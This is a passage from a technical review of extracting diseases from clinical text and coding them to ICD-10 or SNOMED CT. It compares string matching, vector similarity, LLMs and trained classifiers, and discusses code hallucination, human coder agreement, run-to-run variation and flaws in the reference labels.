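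The drawbacks of a selection step are easy to underestimate. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, researchers used an LLM to exclude people with dementia and other brain conditions from a reference group for brain scans. The LLM answered one screening question about each of 210,761 clinical summaries and flagged 17,932 for a fuller prompt. The researchers checked 100 summaries by hand and report a sensitivity (recall) of 0.96.

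That figure does not apply to the whole collection, because half of the checked summaries were ones the workflow had marked positive. Only 25 came from the 192,829 that the screening question had rejected, and manual review found that two of those 25 should have been positive. If 8% of all the rejected summaries were wrong, the screening question missed about 15,000 positive summaries, while the workflow correctly flagged at most about 7,300, so its recall would be roughly a third. With only 25 summaries, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 26%, but even at 1% the recall would be about 79%.

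## How reliable is the step from a disease mention to a standard code?

Normalisation, the step that gives each disease mention a standard code, is fairly reliable for common diseases and broad categories but much less reliable for rare diseases and detailed codes. In a November 2026 test on short Russian diagnosis phrases, the best system chose the right three-character ICD-10 category 83% of the time. Three doctors who coded the same Scottish emergency diagnoses matched the agreed full code only 76–79% of the time, so people find detailed codes hard too.

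### Why a correct mention can get the wrong code

ICD-10 codes become more specific from left to right. I25 is chronic ischaemic heart disease, I25.4 is an aneurysm or tear of a coronary artery, and I25.42 is a tear. A tool can therefore interpret a diagnosis correctly but assign a code that is too general or has the wrong last character.

Vocabularies also divide diseases differently. The US version of ICD-10 has about 70,000 codes, while SNOMED CT had 107,465 for clinical findings alone in January 2017. *Ontology- and LLM-based Data Harmonization for Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2025) describes an attempt to convert ICD-10 codes into two research vocabularies, MONDO and the Human Phenotype Ontology, by first mapping them to SNOMED CT. This method produced no match for 31% of the codes and more than three matches for 46%.

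Everyday words often fit several codes. A participant who writes "bad back" might have low back pain (M54.5), a slipped disc (M51.2) or scoliosis (M41), and a coder can't tell which from the answer. In their guidelines for coding outpatient letters, Del-Pinto and colleagues tell coders to use a more general code when the text is unclear.

Many identifiers cannot be worked out from a term's meaning. A model can correctly define ataxia as poor coordination and still fail to give its Human Phenotype Ontology identifier, HP:0001251.

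### Ways to choose a code

| Method | How it chooses | Can it write a code that doesn't exist? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Compares the spelling of the mention with names in the vocabulary | No | Misses "sugar" for diabetes unless someone adds it |
| Vector similarity | Compares vectors that represent meaning | No | Picks a related disease, or the nearest entry when none fits |
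| LLM from memory | Generates the code token by token | Yes | Writes a similar but wrong code |
| LLM with a retrieved list | Picks from a few candidates that a search has found | Rarely | Cannot succeed if the search missed the right code |
| Trained classifier | Scores each code in a fixed set, learned from labelled examples | No | Cannot assign a code that was not in the training data |

The string matching that Kellmann and colleagues used for Dutch medicines belongs in the first row. BioSyn, the normaliser in BERN2, combines the first two. Vector methods usually compare a mention's vector *a* with a code description's vector *b* by cosine similarity:

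cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software calculates the similarity for every description and returns the code whose description has the highest value.

### Codes from memory

The best-known evidence against using LLMs as coders is now old. In December 2023, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues gave models from four families the official description of each code and asked for the code (*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, 2024). This tested only the last step, because the models had no survey or record text to interpret. GPT-4 did best, but got only 33.9% of 15,950 US ICD-10 codes exactly right, and 18.5% of its wrong codes did not exist.

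GPT-4 did much better on diseases that doctors see often. It got 75.5% right on 200 codes sampled in proportion to their use at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Mount Sinai cautioned in a press release that the task was artificial and that models might do worse in practice. Real notes are harder to read than official descriptions, but common diseases make up a larger share of them than of a list that counts every code once.

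Most of GPT-4's errors were in the later characters of the code. Of its wrong codes, 86.5% shared at least three consecutive characters with the right one. If those runs started at the first character, as Soroush and colleagues' discussion suggests, GPT-4 chose the right three-character category for about 91% of the descriptions. They attribute the errors partly to tokenization, which splits codes without regard to their structure, and partly to how often each code appears in the training data.

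Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested the explanation about training data in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*. They asked GPT-4o for the identifiers of all 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, and it got 8.8% right. On average, a term appeared 30,903 times in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, but its identifier appeared only 1.1 times, so models had almost no opportunities to learn it. Nobody had used 40% of the terms to annotate a disease, and the models linked only 0.3% of those correctly.

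Fine-tuning does not solve this when the identifiers are arbitrary numbers. In *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), models trained on pairs of terms and identifiers memorised some of the pairs, but could supply unseen identifiers only for genes, whose symbols often resemble their names. ICD-10 codes fall between arbitrary numbers and gene symbols, since neighbouring codes usually stand for related diseases. That may be why LLMs often get close to the right code.

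#### Do newer models still invent codes?

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (early 2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues gave three models hospital discharge summaries with the exact words to code already marked. The models had to write the SNOMED CT codes from memory.

| | Right code | Real but wrong code | Code not in the US edition |
|---|---|---|---|
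| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

The invented codes are easier to catch. Every SNOMED CT identifier ends in a check digit calculated from the digits before it, and this digit was wrong in nearly all the malformed codes. Looking up each code in the current edition would also catch codes from other organisations' editions, such as the British health service's, and retired codes, which made up about 4% of the different codes the models produced. But a lookup cannot catch a real code for the wrong disease, and these errors were two to four times as common.

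The figures in the middle column are uncertain. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, a company that sells coding software, and they used its software to relabel the test data. Some of the "wrong" codes may differ from the software's choices only in level of detail. The last column doesn't depend on those labels, but the phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. A project that codes only diseases might therefore see fewer invented codes.

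A valid code can also look invented if the reference labels use a different edition. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), an LLM could ask unlimited questions of a simulated clinician that had the right diagnoses but could not reveal their codes. Its F1 for the codes was still only 0.44. The paper's example of a "hallucinated" code is M54.50 instead of M54.5, for low back pain. But M54.50 is a real US code, introduced in October 2021 when M54.5 was split, so the model's answer matched the current edition but not the reference labels. A team therefore needs to choose one edition before scoring.

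Invented codes can also distort published scores. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), a study of German tumour diagnoses, found that models recognised the diagnosis far more accurately than they coded it. It calculated its main accuracy figures from valid codes only. If a model writes 60 valid codes for 100 diagnoses and 48 are right, its accuracy is 80% by that method but 48% over all the diagnoses.

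### Lists and trained classifiers

In tests by Born and colleagues, LLMs almost stopped inventing codes when given a list of candidates. Software compared each mention with the official names of SNOMED CT concepts and returned the five nearest. GPT-5.2 then invented no codes, and each Claude model invented one.

Accuracy remained poor. The study's overlap score measures how closely the text the tool marked with each code matches the text marked in the reference, averaged over the codes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 from memory and 0.15 with the list, while KIRI, an open-source dictionary-based system, scored 0.50. KIRI had the advantage of being trained on the relabelled data, and the researchers did not try to improve the search. An index of only official names would probably have missed many abbreviations.

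Born and colleagues conclude that retrieval lowers recall, but their recall figures for the setups without retrieval seem to include mentions that the model found but coded wrongly. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 45% when it found the mentions itself, but it coded only 30% of the mentions correctly when it was given all of them.

Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026) offer a more useful comparison for survey teams in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, because their texts are short. They trained a classifier on 8,552 Russian diagnosis phrases and tested several methods on 1,511 others from separate source files. The methods had to predict the three-character ICD-10 category for each phrase.

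| Method | Right category | Phrases sent to an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 74.3% | None |
| Classifier's top ten, reordered without an LLM | 78.6% | None |
| Classifier's top ten, Qwen3.5 chooses | 80.4% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol from memory | 81.0% | All |
| Combination | 83.2% | 32% |

The combination used a second small model to predict which phrases the classifier had got wrong and an LLM would probably get right. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 33 phrases, so the saving in LLM requests is clearer than the gain in accuracy. The right category was among the classifier's ten candidates for 93% of the phrases, so no model choosing from that list could score higher. When the right category was listed, Qwen3.5 picked it 86% of the time. The study did not give GPT-5.6 Sol the list, so it doesn't show how well the strongest model would do with one.

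GPT-5.6 Sol's 81% shows that a model can now rely on memory to assign short phrases to broad categories. The task didn't require detailed codes, so the result doesn't show that models have overcome their problem with those.

In *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs*, Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) asked 11 models to list every ICD-10 code for each of 1,500 long hospital discharge summaries. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 0.39 for three-character codes, 0.27 for four and 0.24 for five. Models that reason before answering averaged 0.26 at three characters, against 0.22 for the others. These scores are weak evidence about normalisation alone, because the models saw only a list of terms that cTAKES had extracted, and some of the hospital's codes, such as the place where an accident happened, could hardly be inferred from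 such a list.

#### A classifier for 47 classes

Teams that need only a limited set of diseases can train a classifier on their own labelled text. Haag and colleagues did this in Zurich with 38,728 notes from Swiss general practitioners' problem lists. They added an output layer for 47 classes to a German BERT model and assigned each note every class that scored above 0.5. They trained the model on 70% of the notes and kept 15% for a final test, in which it reached a micro F1 of 0.85.

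Asthma, high blood pressure and mood disorders scored above 0.95. Congenital malformations scored 0.52 and "unclear diagnosis" 0.54. Some classes with fewer than 100 labelled notes did well, so rarity alone does not explain the low scores. Haag and colleagues suggest that a class is easier to learn if it has distinctive terms, as dementia does.

The test was easier than routine use in one respect. To balance the classes, the researchers removed 14,316 notes (27% of the original collection) whose only label was the broad ICD-10 chapter for contacts with health services. A classifier in routine use would receive such notes and might assign diseases to some of them. The test notes also came from the same database as the training notes, so the classifier might score lower on notes from other practices.

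The systematic review *Automatic ICD coding using LLMs*, which counts BERT models as LLMs, found external tests in only three of 35 studies. The median F1 was 0.79 for frequent codes and 0.42 for infrequent ones. The first figure is a micro average and the second a macro average, which exaggerates the difference.

### How often do people choose the same code?

The Swiss researchers Wallnöfer, Burgstaller and colleagues (2024) checked how well human coders agreed before training any model. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses*, they had two physicians independently code 26,980 lines from the records of 3,000 patients. They limited the framework to 105 codes so that each would have enough examples to train a model. About half of Haag and colleagues' labelled notes came from this work.

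Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of the codes and between 0.61 and 0.80 for another 28. It was 0.97 for high blood pressure, 0.95 for asthma and 0.91 for type 2 diabetes. The physicians gave 56% of the lines the code for "no diagnosis", because those lines contained symptoms, test results or vague suspicions. They disagreed about this code more often than about any other. A tool that always returns the nearest disease would do badly on such lines.

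Agreement was much lower when coders could use the whole of ICD-10. In *Leveraging Electronic Health Records in International Humanitarian Clinics for Population Health Research* (Draugelis, Hunnewell and colleagues, 2025), trained volunteers coded 8,460 records from clinics for displaced people in Mexico. Two volunteers coded each record independently. Their codes matched in 62% of the records where both gave a single code, and their full sets of codes matched in 14% of the records where both gave several.

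For one patient with a week-long sore throat, green mucus and fever, the first coder recorded enlarged tonsils, a throat infection and fever, while the second recorded a routine check-up. A senior coder agreed with the first. For another patient, who had foot pain, one coder chose pain in an unspecified foot (M79.673) and the other pain in the right foot (M79.671), though the note did not mention a side. The senior coder replaced both with a code for abnormal walking. If such records were used as a reference standard, a tool that assigned M79.673 would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

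Software can come close to people on simple diagnoses. Del-Pinto and colleagues compared commercial coding software with their two rheumatologists, using the codes that a panel of clinicians had agreed on:

| Exact match with the panel | Clinicians | Software |
|---|---|---|
| All diagnosis lines | 78% | 62% |
| Lines with one diagnosis | 88% | 77% |
| Lines with several diagnoses | 21% | 0% |

For lines with one diagnosis, the software's code was within one step of the panel's in the SNOMED CT hierarchy 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the two rheumatologists. The comparison favours the rheumatologists because both sat on the panel. The panel still judged 12% of the software's codes unacceptable, a much larger share than for the rheumatologists. Splitting lines that contain several diagnoses before coding them might narrow the gap.

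A code can be close to the right one in the hierarchy and still be unusable. One clinician coded "Mild colitis" as "Disorder of colon", one step from the right answer, and the panel rejected it as too broad. The software chose "Colitis", which the panel rated good.

### How detailed should the codes be?

Coarser codes hide disagreements. Suppose two people code five survey answers, which are invented here:

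| Answer | Coder A | Coder B | Same full code | Same three characters | Same block of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "asthma" | J45.9 | J45.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "type 2 diabetes, affects my eyes" | E11.3 | E11.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "diabetic since I was a kid" | E10.9 | E14.9 | No | No | Yes |
| "chesty every winter" | J42 | J40 | No | No | Yes |
| "funny turns" | G40.9 | R55 | No | No | No |

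The two coders agree on one answer in five with full codes, two in five with three-character codes and four in five with blocks, which are ranges of related categories. But blocks lose detail, since E10–E14 contains every kind of diabetes and J40–J47 groups asthma with chronic bronchitis. The coders disagree on "funny turns" at every level because one read it as epilepsy and the other as fainting.

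Hartka, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes*, measured the same effect on real text. Three physicians coded 90 diagnoses from Scottish emergency departments, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The researchers used a small model to turn the diagnoses and the ICD-10 descriptions into vectors, and for each diagnosis chose the code whose description had the highest cosine similarity.

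| Agreement with the settled code | First character | First two | First three | Full code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 93–96% | 91–92% | 88–90% | 76–79% |
| Vector similarity | 89% | 86% | 83% | 68% |

Scoring only the first three characters instead of the full code raised the software's score by 15 points and the physicians' by about 12. With only 90 diagnoses, each of the software's figures could be off by seven to ten points. The physicians' scores are also higher because their own choices helped set the reference. LLMs show a similar pattern, and *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) reports that most of their near misses are in the last one or two levels of the US version of ICD-10.

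Whether a coarse code is good enough depends on the research question. Wallnöfer and colleagues put all back problems into one code, M40–M54, and their physicians agreed on it almost perfectly (kappa 0.93). That code would suit a study of how many people have back problems, but it is useless for a study of scoliosis. One of the Zurich classifier's best classes, with an F1 above 0.97, is named "Diseases of liver" but covers K70–K87, which in ICD-10 also includes gallstones and pancreatitis. A researcher who relied on the name would count some people with healthy livers as having liver disease.

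The loss is greatest when a common disease shares a code with a rare one. If 1,000 participants are labelled as having diabetes and 80 of them have type 1, a study that uses the label to look for causes of type 1 would have the wrong disease in 92% of its cases, even if every label were correct.

Merging codes doesn't always improve agreement either. The Swiss physicians agreed less on "other diseases of the musculoskeletal system" (0.74) than on narrow but distinctive diagnoses such as diverticular disease of the intestine (0.97). Coders can't look for a leftover category by name, and they must first rule out every other code. Merging works best when people confuse neighbouring codes and the study doesn't need to separate them.

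A team can merge detailed codes at any time but must return to the text to split broad ones. It is therefore safer to store the most detailed code the text supports, along with the original words, and to choose the level of detail for each analysis.

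## Where do the errors come from?

Extraction errors have four main sources: the words around a disease name, the quality of the text, the way the tool works, and the human labels used to score it. The first two affect rule-based systems and neural taggers most. LLMs usually handle context and odd wording better, but they can miss diseases or add ones the text doesn't mention, and they may give different answers when rerun. Some apparent errors are correct answers that the annotators missed or classified differently.

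The table gives an invented example of each cause. "Taggers" means neural taggers with no separate step for assertion status.

| Cause | Example | Possible error | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "never had epilepsy" | Epilepsy | Taggers |
| Past illness | "asthma till I was 10" | Current asthma | Taggers, rules |
| Relatives | "caring for dad with Parkinson's" | Participant has Parkinson's | Taggers, rules |
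| Suspicion | "?lupus, await bloods" | Confirmed lupus | Taggers, rules |
| Inference from a medicine | "takes metformin" for polycystic ovary syndrome | Diabetes | LLMs |
| Misspelling | "athsma" | No disease | Rules |
| Abbreviation | "MS", meaning mitral stenosis | Multiple sclerosis | Rules, small LLMs |
| Contradictory or copied notes | "Probable lupus" in ten notes, "lupus ruled out" in one | Lupus | Any tool, if one positive note makes a case |
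| Missing question | "only when pregnant" | No disease, or the wrong one | Taggers, rules |
| Omission | A list of nine illnesses | Seven illnesses | LLMs |
| Invention | "sore knees" | Arthritis | LLMs |
| Long record | One mention of epilepsy in 200 pages | No epilepsy | LLMs |
| Prompt wording | "kidney disease" or "kidney problems" in the prompt | Kidney stones count only with one wording | LLMs |
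| Repeated runs | "bit wheezy, maybe asthma" | Yes on Monday, no on Tuesday | LLMs |
| Model update | Same text, same prompt, newer model | A different label | LLMs run by a provider |
| Human labels | An annotator overlooks "gout" | A correct answer counts as a false positive | Whichever tool finds most |

### The words around the disease name

In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched notes from Texas Children's Hospital for side effects of trofinetide, a drug for a rare developmental disorder. Clinicians read 56 patients' notes from successive six-month periods and judged for each period whether the drug was causing diarrhoea. They answered yes for 47 of 183 periods, so a program that always answered no would have been right 74.3% of the time.

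| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the word | 37.2% | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| The same, without negated and past mentions | 42.1% | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, any diarrhoea | 75.2% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, severe diarrhoea | 84.2% | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Searching the notes for the word "diarrhea" found nearly every case, but 72% of its positives were wrong. The notes contained phrases such as "denies diarrhea", "had diarrhea last year" and "call if diarrhea develops". Filtering out negated and past mentions barely helped, partly because the clinicians mostly counted only diarrhoea that needed attention, which a word filter cannot detect. An earlier set of rules by the same researchers had reached 70.9% on a similar test, so the 42.1% is weak evidence against rules in general.

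Claude read the context better, but with a prompt about any diarrhoea it was hardly more accurate than always answering no. The researchers picked the best of five prompts on the same 183 periods, and the differences between prompts could be due to chance, so 84.2% is probably too high.

Claude sometimes recorded past problems as current, even though the prompt had warned against this. Clinicians checked 102 of its decisions about 17 other features and disagreed with ten, mostly for this reason. Relatives' illnesses are also difficult, even for a fine-tuned LLM that did well on the rest of the Japanese case reports.

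LLMs are more likely than people to record a disease that the text only hints at. Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to look for conditions such as diabetes and heart disease in 250 Spanish cancer patients' histories. Both models inferred diseases from medicines more often than doctors did, even where the medicine had other uses. GPT-4 recorded chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in five of ten runs on a history that mentioned mild emphysema and years of smoking but not the disease itself. It also sometimes recorded a condition when the note contained only the condition's heading and a colon.

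These models date from 2023, but GPT-5.2 made a few similar errors in the multiple sclerosis notes described earlier. Prompting the model to count only named diagnoses removes the false positives but also misses patients whose medicine is the only sign of their disease.

### Problems in the text

Better models have reduced some of the errors caused by abbreviations. GPT-3.5 had difficulty with "DM" (diabetes mellitus) and "AF" (atrial fibrillation), while GPT-4 correctly interpreted most of the abbreviations in the Spanish histories. In a rule-based system, someone has to list each abbreviation, and a list is not enough to determine what "MS" means in a particular note.

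Published scores are often a poor guide to how well a tool handles messy writing. *CardioLM* (2026) tests taggers for heart disease in seven languages, but it uses published case reports, which lack the dense abbreviations and typing errors of everyday notes. Lay wording is another problem, and *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness themselves.

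Some errors arise because the text contradicts itself. One Spanish history described an "active smoker (1 month since quitting, 1 pack/day since age 14-16)". GPT-3.5 recorded a current smoker in six of ten runs, and GPT-4 made one error in ten runs. No tool can be reliable here until the team decides how long a person must have stopped smoking to count as an ex-smoker.

#### Answers without their question

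A survey answer such as "only when pregnant" is unclear without its question. Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026) found the same problem with hospital discharge notes in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*. They gave LLMs 15 sentences at a time, which sometimes separated a list of medicines from its heading, "Discharge Medications". The models then failed to recognise that the next doctor had to follow up on the list. Including the question with each survey answer takes little effort and should prevent the equivalent error.

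#### Copied, misdated and unreadable documents

Hospital records also have problems that can't be seen in a single note. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 10,000 patients at University Medicine Essen in Germany. Removing duplicates cut the typical patient's documents by a third. The stored date matched the date in the text for at most 59% of documents and differed by more than a day for 37%. The software also rejected a median of 10% of a patient's documents as unreadable scans.

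The researchers first tried to select relevant documents by date, category and hospital visit, but gave up because this information was so often wrong or missing. They then built an agent, an LLM that searches and opens documents that look useful until it has enough evidence, then attaches the source passage to each answer. The agent can work around a wrong date or category, but it cannot recover text from a scan that the software has rejected.

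### Omission, invention and long records

The Essen team tested the agent, which used the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.6, on 74 items of information about each of 99 lymphoma patients. Nuclear-medicine physicians checked all 7,326 results against the records and accepted 96.5%. Acceptance depended strongly on the type of item:

| Type of item | All results accepted | Accepted when the agent gave an answer | Accepted when it left a blank |
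|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | 98.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Number | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Yes or no | 98.6% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Free text | 96.0% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Date | 84.3% | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| Table | 79.8% | 71.2% | 98.9% |

The agent did worst on dates and tables because they depend on events scattered over years. It left 202 dates blank, but the records contained 61 of them. When it gave a wrong date, it had often chosen the wrong event. The tables, such as a list of all treatments, had missing or extra rows. The physicians accepted the date of death or last follow-up for only 55 of the 99 patients. A study could rely on such a system much more to identify who has lymphoma than to determine when each treatment began.

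The agent missed information more often than it invented it. The physicians classed no value as invented and found only one answer where the agent should have left a blank, although some tables contained guessed dates. The paper's list of errors understates the omissions. It includes only nine "missed extractions", but the physicians had to fill in 92 blanks, most of which they classed as "incorrect value".

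The true error rate could be higher than 3.5% because one physician checked each value after seeing the agent's answer, which makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake. The study also had no simpler system for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the agent's searching helped.

#### Fourteen models on Finnish records

An alternative to searching is to give the model the whole record. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, did this with 14 open models, running them on the researchers' own computers. They asked up to 21 questions about each of 183 patients who had had breast cancer screening or treatment, such as which breast was affected, and scored 1,664 answers. Four of the models show the range:

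| Accuracy | All records | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter | Compressed to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 96.4% | 93.8% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 50.4% | 61.3% | 40.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama-Poro-2 70B (Finnish) | 90.6% | 92.6% | 6.2% | 6.8% |

The best models lost only two or three points on the longest records. The Finnish-language model's score dropped sharply because those records exceeded its input limit. Its 90.6% covers only the questions whose records fit within that limit. The quarters also contain different patients and questions, so length may not explain the whole decline for the other models.

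As in Essen, timing was difficult. The models differed most on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, with accuracy ranging from 4.7% to 98.7%. A rule-based baseline that searched the record for the answer's exact words got 45.4% of all questions right, which suggests that the answer often required more than finding a phrase.

The last column shows the effect of compression, which hospitals use to fit models on cheaper computers by storing each weight with fewer bits. Llama 3.1 70B lost 30 points when compressed to 8 bits but only three when compressed to 4 bits, which discards more detail. This suggests that the larger loss came from how the software handled that model at 8 bits and was not inevitable. Either way, a team that compresses a model after testing it has to test it again.

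### The wording of the prompt

Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked each question in a second wording with the same meaning. Llama 3.1 70B gave equivalent answers to both 97.3% of the time. In 16 cases, about 1% of the questions, one wording produced the right answer and the other produced an error that an oncologist considered clinically significant. Neither wording was consistently better across the models, so a team cannot avoid the problem by finding a better wording. The order of fields in a template had much larger effects on small models in the Portuguese heart study described earlier.

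Telling a model exactly what to extract probably helps more than telling it which items are important. In the trofinetide study, specifying which diarrhoea to count raised precision from 0.51 to 0.71. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) told a model which seven items in an ultrasound report were the most critical. This gave the model no new information about how to read those items, and accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change compared with the variation between reports.

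### Different answers on repeated runs

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes *repeatability*, which is agreement between runs under identical conditions, from *reproducibility*, which is agreement when a specified condition changes, such as the user or the set-up. LLMs often lack repeatability, and how much their output varies between identical runs depends on the task.

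In the trofinetide study, the final decision changed for only seven to nine of 2,260 notes between any two of three runs. None of these changes affected a patient's result, because another positive note usually covered the same period. GPT-4 was less consistent on the Spanish histories, changing at least one label in 26.4% of them over ten runs. Each run labelled many conditions, which gave more chances for a change, but much of the variation came from ambiguous passages like the one about the smoker.

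Missing information also makes answers less stable. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* compares two runs on research papers, which agreed on 98.2% of items that a paper reported and 77.2% of items that it did not. If the same holds for surveys, the label for a vague answer that names no disease is more likely to change between runs than the label for "I have asthma".

Overall scores can hide these changes. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two runs of GPT-5.4 that judged whether 1,131 publications belonged in a review. The runs had very similar F1 scores but disagreed on 94 publications (8.3%). One run found 14 relevant publications that the other missed, and the other found 15 that the first missed, so the totals barely changed. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on clinical questions,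 the standard deviation of F1 over five runs was at most 0.4 points. Yet the model gave the same set of answers all five times for only 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the test and set-up.

Dalmia and colleagues ran each of their models once because they wrongly assumed that runs at temperature zero are always identical. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a paper on removing identifying details from notes, also used temperature zero but repeated its best methods five times to measure the variation. It also mentions a newer model that does not accept a temperature setting.

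*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) is the broadest test, covering seven commercial models, each through two services. None of the 14 combinations gave identical output for all 49 prompts throughout the experiment, and 12 changed at least one label. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 gave opposite answers in two runs on the same day about whether a study of a glucose meter met a requirement, and answered "Cannot determine" in the other three runs. The documents were about devices, not patients, so the rates may differ for disease extraction.

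#### When the provider changes the model

Ten of those 12 combinations changed a label within a single day. The other two changed only between days, which could be due to an unannounced update or to chance. A team that gets new answers from the same prompt usually can't tell whether the provider has changed the model, the hardware or nothing. The ten GPT-4 runs on the Spanish histories took place on ten consecutive days, so the cause of any differences between them is also unclear.

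Random changes between runs tend to cancel out in totals, but an update can push many labels the same way, for instance if the new model is more likely to infer diabetes from metformin. The risk is greatest in a cohort study that codes one questionnaire this year and the next one three years later. Running the model locally avoids unannounced updates, because its weights stay the same until someone replaces or compresses them.

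### Errors in the human labels

People make mistakes of a different kind. Li and colleagues compared three LLMs with a research assistant at extracting 185 items from each of 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic. All the reports were about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The best model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, got 86.0% of the items right, making about 26 errors per report. The assistant got 98.4% right, making about three.

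The LLM rarely misinterpreted the medical content. It typically made errors in filling in the form, such as entering a three-dimensional measurement in one field instead of three. It did well on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), but worse on free text (80.0%) and categories (77.3%), where it had to interpret negation and match synonyms to the form's terms. Its accuracy fell below 65% on a few reports with unusual layouts or many negated findings.

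Weighted by the number of items, the four scores average about 78%, not 86%, so the breakdown probably leaves out some items, perhaps the blank ones. Li and colleagues describe the two sets of errors as complementary and suggest that people mainly review the categories and free text. This is a reasonable way to save time, but the LLM made almost nine times as many errors in total, and the study had only one human extractor.

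Tired or hurried annotators also overlook things. In the Spanish study, the doctors missed 64 conditions and GPT-4 missed 18. However, 24 of the doctors' misses were cases of kidney disease, partly because some doctors did not count kidney stones. Better instructions would probably have prevented many of those misses.

If the reference standard includes annotators' omissions, a tool can have correct answers marked wrong, as GPT-5.2 did on the multiple sclerosis notes. An oncologist reviewed the 78 answers by Llama 3.1 70B that the Finnish study's automatic scorer had marked wrong, and judged 15 correct, 15 to be minor errors and 48 to be clinically significant errors. Nobody reviewed the answers that the scorer had marked right, so there may be more than 48 clinically significant errors.

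The unusually strict labelling of the Finnish records also made the test easier. One oncologist labelled the records twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer to 87.4% of 1,927 questions. The researchers dropped the other 242, which were probably the most ambiguous, so the models' accuracy on everyday records is likely to be lower than 95%.

Sometimes the labels follow a convention that a reasonable reader would not guess. In the discharge notes that Dalmia and colleagues used, everything under the heading "Discharge Instructions" was automatically labeled as an instruction to the patient. An instruction to stop taking Lasix, a diuretic, often had only that label, so a model that also labeled it a medication change was scored as making a false positive.

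Researchers can also be too generous when they explain their tool's errors. Palacios and colleagues attribute all 29 of Claude's errors on diarrhoea to causes other than misreading: 14 to a different threshold for severity, 12 to evidence in a neighbouring six-month period, and three to evidence missing from the notes. But they sorted the errors with an automatic rule instead of rereading the notes. The clinicians had no written guideline, so it is hard to say whose threshold was right.

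### Differences between patients and languages

A tool can be accurate on average but less accurate for some groups, and few studies are large enough to show this. Thakkar and colleagues' COVID-19 study found that the rule-based BioMedICUS generally did better than the fine-tuned LLaMA models across race and gender groups. They could check this only on the Minnesota notes, because the Mayo Clinic notes did not include race or gender.

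Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, later tested LLaMA models on notes about people with a nerve-stimulating implant. The largest model did equally well for men and women. A smaller one had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. The test set had only 29 patients, and if its racial mix matched the whole collection, it included perhaps one Asian and two Black patients. The gap could therefore reflect how one patient's doctor writes. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

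Privacy rules can prevent researchers from comparing patient groups. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) could not compare them by age, ethnicity or deprivation because the data controllers did not allow linking documents to patients.

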